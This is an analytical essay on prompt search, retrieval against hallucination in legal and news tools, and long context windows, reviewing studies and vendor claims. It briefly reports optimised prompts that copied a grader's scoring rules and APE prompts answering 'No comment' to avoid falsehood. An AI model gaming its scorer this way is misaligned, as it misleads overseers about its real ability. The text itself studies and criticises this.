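The famous gain came from PaLM 2-L, a model without instruction tuning. The instruction-tuned text-bison gained about half as much, and that was in the best of four OPRO runs with different optimisers. Another run only equalled "Let's think step by step", and the one with GPT-4 as optimiser fell short of it. With no instruction at all, text-bison scored far higher than PaLM 2-L. The two models may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that instruction tuning had already provided much of the improvement that a clever prompt could.

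A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. APE's prompt raised scores slightly on InstructGPT and text-bison but lowered them by 13 points on PaLM 2-L. OPRO's "Take a deep breath" also worked on two other sets of mathematics problems, where it beat "Let's think step by step" by more than nine points, but these tests again used the model for which OPRO had chosen it.

OPRO's reported gains extended beyond school mathematics. Its prompts beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 of the 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks with PaLM 2-L, and on 15 with text-bison.

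### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a program tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 50 questions. Luck alone will spread out the scores. The standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points.

The best of 20 independent scores will on average be nearly two standard errors above the true accuracy, so the winner will appear to be about 90% accurate. The program will seem to have found a gain of ten points, although no prompt is better than any other. This false gain grows as the program tries more prompts, and with 200 the winner will appear to be about 94% accurate.

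In practice the error is usually smaller, because the program scores every prompt on the same questions and prompts tend to fail on the same hard ones. Luck can affect the comparison only on questions where the prompts disagree, but there can be many of these. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counted the individual answers that changed during prompt searches on five benchmarks. In five of nine configurations, at least five times as many answers changed as the overall score suggested, because newly correct answers cancelled out newly wrong ones. In one case, 17 answers changed but the net change was one. If a rewording flips 16 answers at random, the number of correct answers will typically rise or fall by about four, and a search for the highest score will favour the rewordings that gained by chance.

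The remedy is to score the winning prompt again on questions that weren't used to choose it. Yang and colleagues had separate test questions, but by default they set aside no validation set, and they reported the prompts with the highest test scores, which means they also used the test questions to pick the winner. On BIG-Bench Hard, their search used at most 50 examples per task, as in the invented example above. They report that scores on the search examples were often 5–20% higher than on the test.

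Most of the 8.4-point gain from the "deep breath" prompt on PaLM 2-L should be real. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of a score is only about 1.1 points, and picking the best of 20 equally good finalists would add about two points. APE's 2.3-point gain on the same benchmark could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points if the two prompts' mistakes are unrelated.

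### Tests on other models

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the GSM8K experiment with four smaller open models and Google's larger Gemini-Pro. Each model served as both optimiser and scorer.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | Same phrase plus two worked examples | OPRO's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
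| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

On three of the five models, OPRO did worse than the standard prompt "Let's think step by step". Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models are not capable enough to improve their own prompts. That explains Gemini-Pro's success, but it doesn't fit the Llama models, where the smallest gained five points and the largest lost eleven. For both the smallest and the largest, OPRO settled on "The correlation is present", which has no obvious connection to school mathematics. If the search had included "Let's think step by step" among its starting candidates, it could have kept that phrase when it found nothing better.

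The search also depended on human wording. A person writes the instructions in OPRO's meta-prompt, and when Zhang and colleagues tried four versions with LLaMa-2-13b, accuracy ranged from 10% to 31%. The process was slow, too, taking 21 hours to find and test the Gemini-Pro prompt, compared with four hours for "Let's think step by step".

A more recent paper, *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026), tested GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks with 200 test questions each. In its prompt search, the model reviewed the questions it had got wrong and rewrote the prompt over three rounds. The search avoided the best-of-many error by using one set of examples to find mistakes, a second to choose the best prompt and a third to compute the final score.

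The plain starting prompts averaged 74.5%. The search used hundreds of examples to rewrite the instructions, and the resulting prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, depending on how many examples it could use. Adding some of those examples to the prompt, with their answers, seemed to help, raising the average to as much as 77.8%, or 78.3% with the five most similar examples for each question. The uncertainty in these averages is a little over one point, so the study could have missed a small gain from optimisation. It also used the team's own reconstruction of PE2, a published method whose code was unavailable.

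### Newer models need less instruction

Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested one prompt on three OpenAI models, comparing it with the usual step-by-step request on GSM8K. The prompt told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and barred it from using common sense or outside knowledge. Khan wrote the prompt himself, so the study tests elaborate prompting in general and does not directly test prompt search.

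On 100 problems, the strict prompt scored 93% with GPT-4o-mini and 97% with GPT-4o, compared with 91% and 93% for the simple prompt. In one problem where the strict prompt helped, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-4o reduced the number for absences twice when given the simple prompt, but with the strict prompt it multiplied 0.75 by the 16 guests and got the right answer.

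The order reversed on GPT-5, where the strict prompt scored 94.0% on 1,317 problems and the simple one scored 96.4%. Khan argues that rules that had kept weaker models from overthinking made the stronger one too literal.

The advantage on GPT-4o is four problems, which could be chance. The reversal on GPT-5 is about 31 problems and is harder to dismiss, even though Khan ran each problem only once. But it is not certain which model he tested, because the version name he gives for GPT-5 contains a date in October 2024, many months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

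Microsoft researchers had seen something similar in medicine. Medprompt, their 2023 prompting method for GPT-4, combined worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a vote among several answers. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), they found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did better on medical questions without Medprompt than GPT-4 did with it. Adding worked examples to o1-preview's prompt made its performance worse.

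Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for the kinds of edit that make prompts worse. They collected nearly 20,000 before-and-after pairs of prompts from DSPy, GEPA and a third tool, TextGrad, covering 11 benchmarks and models that included GPT-5.2. Their main analysis used the 2,095 pairs from DSPy. Adding general exhortations such as "make sure to" or "ensure" was associated with a drop in accuracy of about ten points on mathematics problems. Asking for short or simple answers was associated with a drop of about eight points on logic problems. Telling the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about six points on tasks that involve following a sequence.

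So an edit that helps with one kind of task may hurt with another, which would explain why optimised prompts often fail to transfer. But Gong and Wen don't test this directly by moving finished prompts between benchmarks, and their evidence is observational. Optimisers tend to add exhortations when a prompt is already failing, so the exhortations may be a result of poor performance rather than its cause. The researchers adjusted for the length of the earlier prompt, its room for improvement and several other factors, but not for the full history of the search. The mathematics result also comes mainly from one of two benchmarks, on which the models already averaged 97%, so edits had far more room to lower scores than to raise them.

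### Prompt search on strong reasoning models

Yang and Li's preprint reports the most direct test on current models. They ran four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, mainly on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash. Some rewrite the prompt freely, while the others run a structured search, changing one component at a time, such as the role assigned to the model, the examples or the output format.

On three business-style tasks, structured search starting from the ordinary prompt barely changed the scores. In financial analysis, for example, the score went from 0.6666 to 0.6664. GEPA gained 0.0024 on the same task, less than the variation Yang and Li saw when they ran an unchanged prompt twice on the same day. A version of the search that began with rules about the model's supposed weaknesses did much worse, and in three of five runs on the financial task the score fell to about 0.13.

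These null results are weaker evidence than the reported decimals suggest, because each business task had only 20 final test examples. If every answer were either right or wrong, the standard error at this score level would be about ten points. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since the answers received graded scores and the comparisons used the same examples, but a gain of a few points could still have gone unnoticed. Yang and Li's noise estimate covers variation between repeated runs on the same 20 examples, but not the variation that comes from which 20 they chose.

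Better evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The methods all scored between 85.3% and 86.8% on the 190 questions in the final test. GEPA went through 28 rounds of rewriting and adopted none of the new prompts.

GEPA had one clear success, on financial analysis with gpt-6, where it raised the score from 0.704 to 0.844, a gain of 0.14. (The paper gives the final score as 0.891 in one place, which doesn't match the stated gain.) Yang and Li found that part of the new prompt reproduced the scoring rules, including the summary template the marking program expected. GEPA's optimiser had derived these from the feedback on failed answers. Without that section, the prompt scored 0.809, so the scoring rules accounted for about 0.035 of the gain. Yang and Li credit the remaining 0.105 to better instructions, such as a clearer order of calculations and clearer accounting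 terms.

Including knowledge of the scoring rules in a prompt is cheating if the aim is to measure financial ability, but it is appropriate if a real customer wants summaries in a particular form. A similar problem arose in 2022, when Zhou and colleagues used APE to search for prompts that made InstructGPT more truthful. Some of the top candidates had the model answer "No comment", which is never false but doesn't answer the question.

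The gpt-6 result comes from a single task with the same small test set. A second optimiser found no improvement there, and GEPA had found none on that task with qwen3.8-flash. Yang and Li also discovered that the service supplying gpt-6 sometimes switched to a different model without notice, and they had to discard several other measurements. The result shows that free rewriting can still help a very capable model, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

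### The case for prompt search

The most ambitious argument for GEPA is its comparison with reinforcement learning, which it could plausibly outperform because it can use more information from each failure. Reinforcement learning typically reduces a long attempt to a single reward, whereas a written account of the same attempt might show that the model read the right document and then copied the wrong figure from it. A model that rewrites prompts can use that detail, which matters most when attempts are few and expensive. But the comparison only covers adapting a finished model to a particular task. It doesn't show that rewriting prompts could replace the large-scale reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. That training changes the model's weights and improves its performance on problems nobody has written a prompt for.

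Small improvements also matter more in programs that call a model several times, the kind DSPy was built for, because errors compound across steps, as in an agent loop. Many failures in these programs are formatting errors, in which one step produces sensible output that the next can't parse. Vicuna scored zero in the ALFWorld household tests because of such an error. A better prompt can address this kind of error, though it won't always fix it in a weak model.

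Small models may benefit more than stronger ones. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) ran small models on programming problems with and without step-by-step thinking. They used a larger model to analyze the cases where thinking had changed the result and condense the lessons into short advice, such as checking the types of the inputs before predicting what a program will do. They report that the advice helped many of the small models, and that advice based on one model's mistakes sometimes helped another. This is attractive because a small model with good advice can skip some of the expensive thinking.

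Even Yang and Li found some evidence in favour of prompt search. They designed a safeguard that returned to the original prompt whenever the case for a new one looked doubtful. In 77 further comparisons, many of them in creative writing and summarising, taking the prompt with the highest validation score worked better than using the safeguard, partly because the original prompt was often worse than the optimised one.

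### Which errors a prompt can remove

Yang and Li sort errors into three kinds by what the model lacks. In the first, the model doesn't know a fact or can't do the task at all. In the second, it doesn't have enough space to answer. When the researchers capped replies at 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15 with every optimisation method, since no instruction can fit a long calculation into a short reply. In the third, the model misunderstands what the user wants, such as the format of a date or the meaning of an ambiguous term, and a better prompt can fix these errors. The evidence that prompts can't fix the first two kinds is stronger than the evidence that search reliably fixes the third, because Yang and Li's own structured searches gained almost nothing on real tasks.

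Their scheme leaves out the errors that prompting was most famous for fixing. InstructGPT and PaLM 2-L could solve many school mathematics problems but often failed unless the prompt got them to work through the steps. On GSM8K, the best prompt in these studies beat no prompt by 33 points for InstructGPT and 46 for PaLM 2-L. The gap was 12 points for text-bison, and only seven for GPT-4o-mini and nine for GPT-4o. Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, because a model that already gets 88% right can't gain 46 points. But search didn't help on GPQA-Diamond either, even though about one answer in seven was still wrong. More likely, developers trained models to work through the steps unprompted.

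As of 2026, prompt search is useful for fitting a model to a particular job, and Gong and Wen describe it as an increasingly practical alternative to adjusting the model's weights. But it fell short of the large, general gains it promised. The most valuable prompts it used to find were those that got a model to reason, and models are now trained to reason without them. Training can't teach a model a company's private conventions or a customer's unstated preferences, so prompt search will probably remain useful however capable models become.

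## Retrieval as a cure for hallucination

Rewording a prompt cannot give a model a fact it never learned. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) tries to get around this by searching a collection of documents and giving the model the relevant passages along with the question. A model can usually give the year of a famous court case from memory, but for an obscure case it may give a plausible but wrong year. A RAG system looks the case up first. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025) describes this as moving the model from a closed-book setting to an open-book one.

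Many people expected retrieval to end hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Lawyers had particular reason to hope so, because in 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and similar incidents followed. Companies that sell legal research tools soon promised that retrieval would prevent such errors.

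### From documents to a cited answer

A typical RAG system works as follows.

1. The developer splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long, because a single paragraph of a long court opinion may be all that matters.
2. A program called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the encoder so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system stores these in an index.
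3. When a user types a question, an encoder turns that into a vector too.
4. The system scores every passage by how closely its vector matches the question's, and keeps the best few. Some systems then use a slower, more careful model to put these in a better order.
5. The system builds a prompt from the question, the chosen passages and an instruction to answer from them. The model writes the answer and cites the passages it used.

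*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), a survey, calls this kind of search "dense" retrieval. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but suppose they had only two, measuring how much a text concerns courts and how much it concerns cooking. A question about an appeal might be (0.9, 0.1). A passage about appeals at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and a soup recipe at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18.

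The retrieval score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, not whether the passage is true, still in force or an answer to the question. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, LexisNexis's legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case, apparently because the order was short and used the word "judge" nine times, and the plaintiff was called William Luther. Another judge had written the order, and almost nobody had ever cited it.

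### From "reduces" to "eliminating"

The early research claims were modest. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues for the basic design of retrieval followed by generation, and as evidence that the technique does well on general questions. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021) reported that chatbots invented facts regardless of their size or training data, and that retrieval "significantly reduces" the problem. Those experiments used only Wikipedia, where retrieval is easier than in a law library because most articles are about one clearly named thing and aim to be correct.

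By 2023 the vendors' wording had become much stronger.

| Company | Product | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casetext | CoCounsel | 2023 | "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'" |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 2023 | It would "avoid" hallucinations by relying on trusted Westlaw content |
| LexisNexis | Lexis+ AI | October 2023 | "hallucination-free linked legal citations" |
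| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | February 2024 | Retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" |

Magesh and colleagues, who collected most of these statements, summarise Casetext's position as "eliminating" hallucinations. They found that none of the companies gave clear evidence for its claims. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million and then built its Westlaw tool.

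Casetext said that its product would answer from known sources or not "answer at all". LexisNexis promised only that the linked citations would be free of hallucination, a promise that did not cover the sentences around them. But its launch announcement also spoke of "trusted results", and a busy lawyer could easily miss the distinction. LawNext's *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023) put "hallucination-free answers" in its headline.

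The "nearly zero" remark came from Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw. The full quotation, in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), shows that he meant a narrow kind of error, because he added that his team didn't "see very often a made-up case name or a made-up statute". A tool that rarely invented cases or statutes could still misdescribe the real cases it cited.

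### How the Stanford team tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the evaluation. Preregistration matters because a researcher who can choose the questions afterwards can make any tool look good or bad. The team disclosed one exception, a question about abortion law that it had already tried, and reworded a few others during the test. Excluding the reworded questions changed the results little.

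Eighty of the questions concerned general legal research, including some from practice bar exams. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for example because American appeals courts disagree on the point. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

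The researchers typed each question into Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They also gave GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval, telling it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. People with legal training scored every answer by hand. Another scorer, who had seen only the written criteria, checked 48 answers and agreed with the original verdict 85% of the time.

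An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that didn't support it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "No" is incorrect. "Yes" is accurate if it cites the 2015 case that established the right, but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A "yes" without a source counts as incomplete, and so does a refusal.

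| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated by division from the others, changes how the tools compare considerably. Ask Practical Law AI seems as reliable as Lexis+ AI only because it left most questions unanswered. It searches only articles written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, so it often has nothing relevant to find.

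GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, on more than a third of all questions. This supports the older claim that retrieval reduces errors. But when Magesh and colleagues looked only at direct answers, the two Thomson Reuters tools were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two is the closest the study comes to testing one model with and without retrieval. The comparison is imperfect because the Westlaw tool has its own prompts and other software, and because the instruction not to hedge probably made GPT-4 answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

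With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five points for a rate of 17% and six or seven points for 33%, so the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be chance. Part of the gap is due to length, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and longer answers have more room for mistakes. If both tools made mistakes at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% would become about 31% at Westlaw's length. Westlaw's actual figure was 44%, so length accounts for a little under half of the difference.

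### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters reasonably objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it wasn't designed to do. LawNext pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" claim, which the study quoted, was about a different product. In one example from Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the same-sex marriage ruling, and attributed the dissent to her views on international copyright. When Greg Lambert, a law-firm knowledge officer, asked the Westlaw tool the same question, it correctly replied that she had not dissented.

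The researchers said Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to that tool. The company then granted access, and the team ran the same questions in late May. LawNext reported in *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) that the tool hallucinated about twice as often as the one Thomson Reuters had called unsuitable. It also gave twice as many accurate answers, because it refused to answer far less often. Dahn then published a post thanking the researchers and offering to work with them, according to TaxProf Blog.

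LexisNexis objected on other grounds. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that a version released in late April had fixed many of the problems. By June, LexisNexis (2024) was quoting the study in its favour, including the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI when it gave an answer.

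The point about the definition is the most serious of these. If hallucination means inventing a case, most of the errors in the study don't count, and LexisNexis's promise about its links may have been nearly true, though Magesh and colleagues mention a report of Lexis+ AI citing cases from 2025 in early 2024. They reply that a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, and be "hallucination-free" in this sense. They also argue that a real citation attached to a false statement may be more dangerous than an invented case, because a lawyer can expose an invented case by looking it up but has to read the opinion to catch a misused one. For someone who relies on the answer, the wider definition is better, but it means that the 17% and 33% can't be compared with a vendor's count of invented cases.

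The researchers concede that they chose hard questions and that their rates aren't estimates of how often the tools err in everyday work. Hard questions are still a fair test of a claim to have eliminated or avoided a problem.

### Two ways to be wrong

A RAG system can fail to find the right passage, or it can find the passage and still answer wrongly. The total error rate combines the two:

P(error) = P(found) × P(error given found) + P(not found) × P(error given not found)

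A hypothetical system finds the right passage 80% of the time. It answers wrongly 10% of the time when it has the passage and 50% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If developers improve the search until it succeeds 95% of the time, the error rate falls to 12%. Even with a perfect search, it would still be 10%, because the model sometimes misreads the passage.

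Refusing to answer can also lower the error rate. If the same system declined every question for which it found nothing, its errors would drop from 18% to 8% without any improvement in search or reading, but a fifth of its users would get no answer. Vendors can therefore lower the error rate by making a system refuse more questions, up to the point where customers stop paying, so an error rate means little without the refusal rate.

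The study documents both failures. One question concerned the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with defendants who were mistaken about the facts while doing something immoral. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding legal term with a different meaning. Another question, from a practice exam, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. To search well, the tool would have had to identify the legal issue first, which is much of what the user wanted it to do.

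Westlaw's answer about *Bragg v. Linden Research*, a dispute over property in the online game Second Life, is a clearer example of misreading. The tool reported that the court had recognised players' full rights in their digital creations, but the passage it cited says that Linden, the defendant, had announced it would recognise them. Ask Practical Law AI made a worse mistake when it described a constitutional test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned the test in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title.

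Some errors are hard to assign to either category. Asked about a bankruptcy deadline, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in tax court. The model may not have received the right text, or it may have failed to use it. The products show users which documents the search returned but not which excerpts the model received, so the researchers couldn't tell which had happened.

They did compare the documents with the answers and estimate what had contributed to each hallucination. An answer could have several causes.

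| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| A source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives the percentage of all questions affected by each cause. Poor retrieval contributed to errors on about 8% of questions for Lexis+ AI, 7% for Westlaw and 6% for Ask Practical Law AI. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of questions for Lexis+ AI and 20% for Westlaw, so nearly all of Westlaw's disadvantage came after the search.

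Better retrieval would therefore have helped the two products to very different degrees. If a perfect search had prevented every hallucination that involved poor retrieval or a source that didn't apply, at least 57% of Westlaw's hallucinations would have remained, affecting 19% of all questions. For Lexis+ AI, the minimum would have been only about 3% of questions. The researchers were judging the causes of errors in closed systems, and the samples were small, but these figures make it hard to believe that better search alone would have kept Thomson Reuters's promise.

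Error rates in the study were lowest on questions with false premises, where one might have expected them to be highest. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and GPT-4 often corrected the premise. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional action can, and cited supporting cases.

### News assistants and the incentive to guess

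Chat assistants that search the open web have a harder job than the legal tools, which searched curated collections, because the web contains satire, outdated reports and mistakes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) on questions about the news. The study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries working in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

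AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. In 31% the sourcing was seriously deficient, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini's rate of significant problems was 76%, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

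The 20% is the figure closest to a hallucination rate, but it includes answers that were only out of date. An answer that summarised an article perfectly but didn't name it could count towards the 45%. The journalists worked for the organisations whose reporting the assistants were using, which gave them expertise but also an interest in proper credit. The study had no comparison group of assistants without search, so it can't show how much search helped. Search must have helped a lot on recent news, because a model without it has no information about events after its training. The EBU reported improvements since an earlier BBC study, but cautioned against comparing the two sets of results directly.

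Better search also doesn't settle what a model does when the search finds nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training and testing reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain. The researchers recommend changing how the main existing tests are scored, because developers will keep optimising for those even if new hallucination tests appear.

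In the error formula, this incentive raises P(error given not found). Retrieval makes that term apply to fewer questions but doesn't reduce it. Retrieval may also make the remaining errors more convincing, because readers are likely to trust an answer with links. Better reading by models would make the term account for a larger share of errors. If the invented system found the right passage 95% of the time and misread it 2% of the time, its error rate would be 4.4%, and more than half of that would come from the 5% of questions on which the search failed.

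### A reduction, and a promise to eliminate

The claim of 2021, that retrieval reduces hallucination, has held up. The legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall, although some of that came from refusing to answer. Retrieval is now an ordinary part of AI products, from legal databases to general chat assistants, and it lets a reader check an answer against its source, which a model working from memory can't offer. Magesh and colleagues themselves think that the tools have considerable value as a first step in legal research. (Some developers later hoped that long context windows would make the search step unnecessary.)

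The stronger claim of 2023 failed when the researchers tested it in 2024. Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations and that retrieval brought them close to zero, but its tool hallucinated on a third of a hard set of questions. Casetext's claim was the boldest, but the study didn't test CoCounsel itself, so the evidence against it is indirect. LexisNexis's claim holds if read as a statement about links. After the test, the company was more careful, saying that "our promise is not perfection" and repeating that the linked citations were free of hallucination.

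The legal results describe products from the spring of 2024. Newer models probably misread their sources less, which could lower the error rate a lot, but the vendors made their promises about products already on sale. Retrieval could also count as a success if judged by the 2021 paper or as a failure if judged by the 2023 advertising, so the hit rate for a list of heralded methods depends partly on which predictions the compiler chooses to score.

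## Long context windows as memory

A RAG system fails when its search misses the right passage. A model that could take in the whole collection at once would not need the search, and a model that could take in years of conversation might seem to remember its user. Both hopes depended on the size of the context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. The standard version of GPT-4 accepted about 8,000 tokens in 2023, and by 2026 a million was normal.

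### How a model reads its context

Everything a model uses to write a reply, apart from what it learned in training, has to fit in its context window. That includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or search results, and the reply itself and any reasoning before it. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, with up to 922,000 for input and the remaining 128,000 for the answer. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, puts a million tokens at roughly 750,000 words.

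The model reads this text with attention. For each token it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what the token needs to know, the key describes what it can offer other tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. In "Yuki put down the lamp because she was tired", the query for "she" should match the key for "Yuki". The model measures each match with a dot product, much as a RAG system does with passages, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

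wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here sⱼ is the score for token j, and the sum runs over every token the model can attend to at that point. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, then repeats the procedure in the next layer.

Full attention scores each token against every other, so n tokens make about n² pairs. A text of 100,000 tokens makes 10 billion pairs, and a text ten times as long makes a trillion, or a hundred times as many. Other parts of the computation grow only tenfold, so the pairs eventually account for most of the computation in very long texts. SoylentNews calls this a major reason why the big laboratories have stopped at about a million tokens. According to aicentral's *The million token models*, a model must also process the whole input before it writes its first word, which can take more than two minutes at full length.

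The formula for the weights also suggests why a long text might be harder to use. The weights always add up to one, and every irrelevant token gets some of the total. Suppose one token matters and scores ten points higher than all the others, which are equally irrelevant. It gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models use many sets of queries and keys in each layer and can learn sharper distinctions.

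### Supplying the same text again

Processing a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. A person who finishes a novel can answer questions about it a week later, while a model needs the novel in its prompt again. Chat programs appear to remember a conversation because they resend it with each new message.

This gets expensive when the text is long. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens, and OpenAI doubles the rate for the entire input if it exceeds 272,000 tokens. Filling the input would cost about $15 per question, whereas using RAG to send 2,000 tokens of relevant passages would cost under two cents. Caching, in which the provider keeps the intermediate results for a text it has just processed, reduces the difference. If the full input came from the cache, the question would cost about 74 cents. But the cache lasts for only 30 minutes or 12 hours, depending on what the customer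 pays. Caching saves processing, but the text must still be in the model's window, so caching is not a form of learning.

Developers can add new information to a model's weights through further training, called fine-tuning. A large enough context window looked like a cheaper alternative, because a company could put its manuals in the prompt.

### Claims of one million to 100 million tokens

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a context window of one million tokens in February 2024 and later two million, according to the March 2026 survey *Long Context Benchmarks*. Magic, a start-up that builds programming models, claimed 100 million in August 2024. In 2025, Meta claimed ten million tokens, or about 15,000 pages, for Llama 4 Scout.

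These claims were about capacity, and people usually left implicit the more important prediction that models would use the capacity well. Du, Tian and colleagues write in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) that longer windows raised expectations of models that could work across several books, a whole code repository or a very long conversation. They cite a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (SQL is the standard language for querying databases). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a million-token window in February 2026, Buntz told researchers that it could process a large regulatory filing in one pass, without dividing it or summarising along the way.

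A few months earlier, in September 2025, Anthropic itself had predicted on its engineering blog that irrelevant material would remain a problem in context windows of every size. It recommended "better management of existing capacity" instead of waiting for larger windows.

The test is whether a model can use information anywhere in a full context window about as well as it uses the same information in a short prompt. If it can't, the window is a poor replacement for search, let alone for memory.

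### The needle test and why it looked solved

The most popular test, needle in a haystack, dates from 2023. The tester hides one sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text, often essays by the investor Paul Graham, and asks the model about it. In a version from Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the question is "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The needle is a sentence about the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week.

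Models soon scored close to 100%, and many people concluded that long context was largely solved. But the question and the needle share most of their distinctive words, so a reader could find the answer by searching for "classmate" in a word processor, without understanding either sentence. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle is unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find, and that a single sentence can hold only a limited amount of evidence. For the paper's own test, people who had read a book wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about it.

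High scores on the needle test showed that attention could reach across a very long text. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that earlier long-context models had failed even this test. But it was a mistake to treat high scores as evidence about harder tasks.

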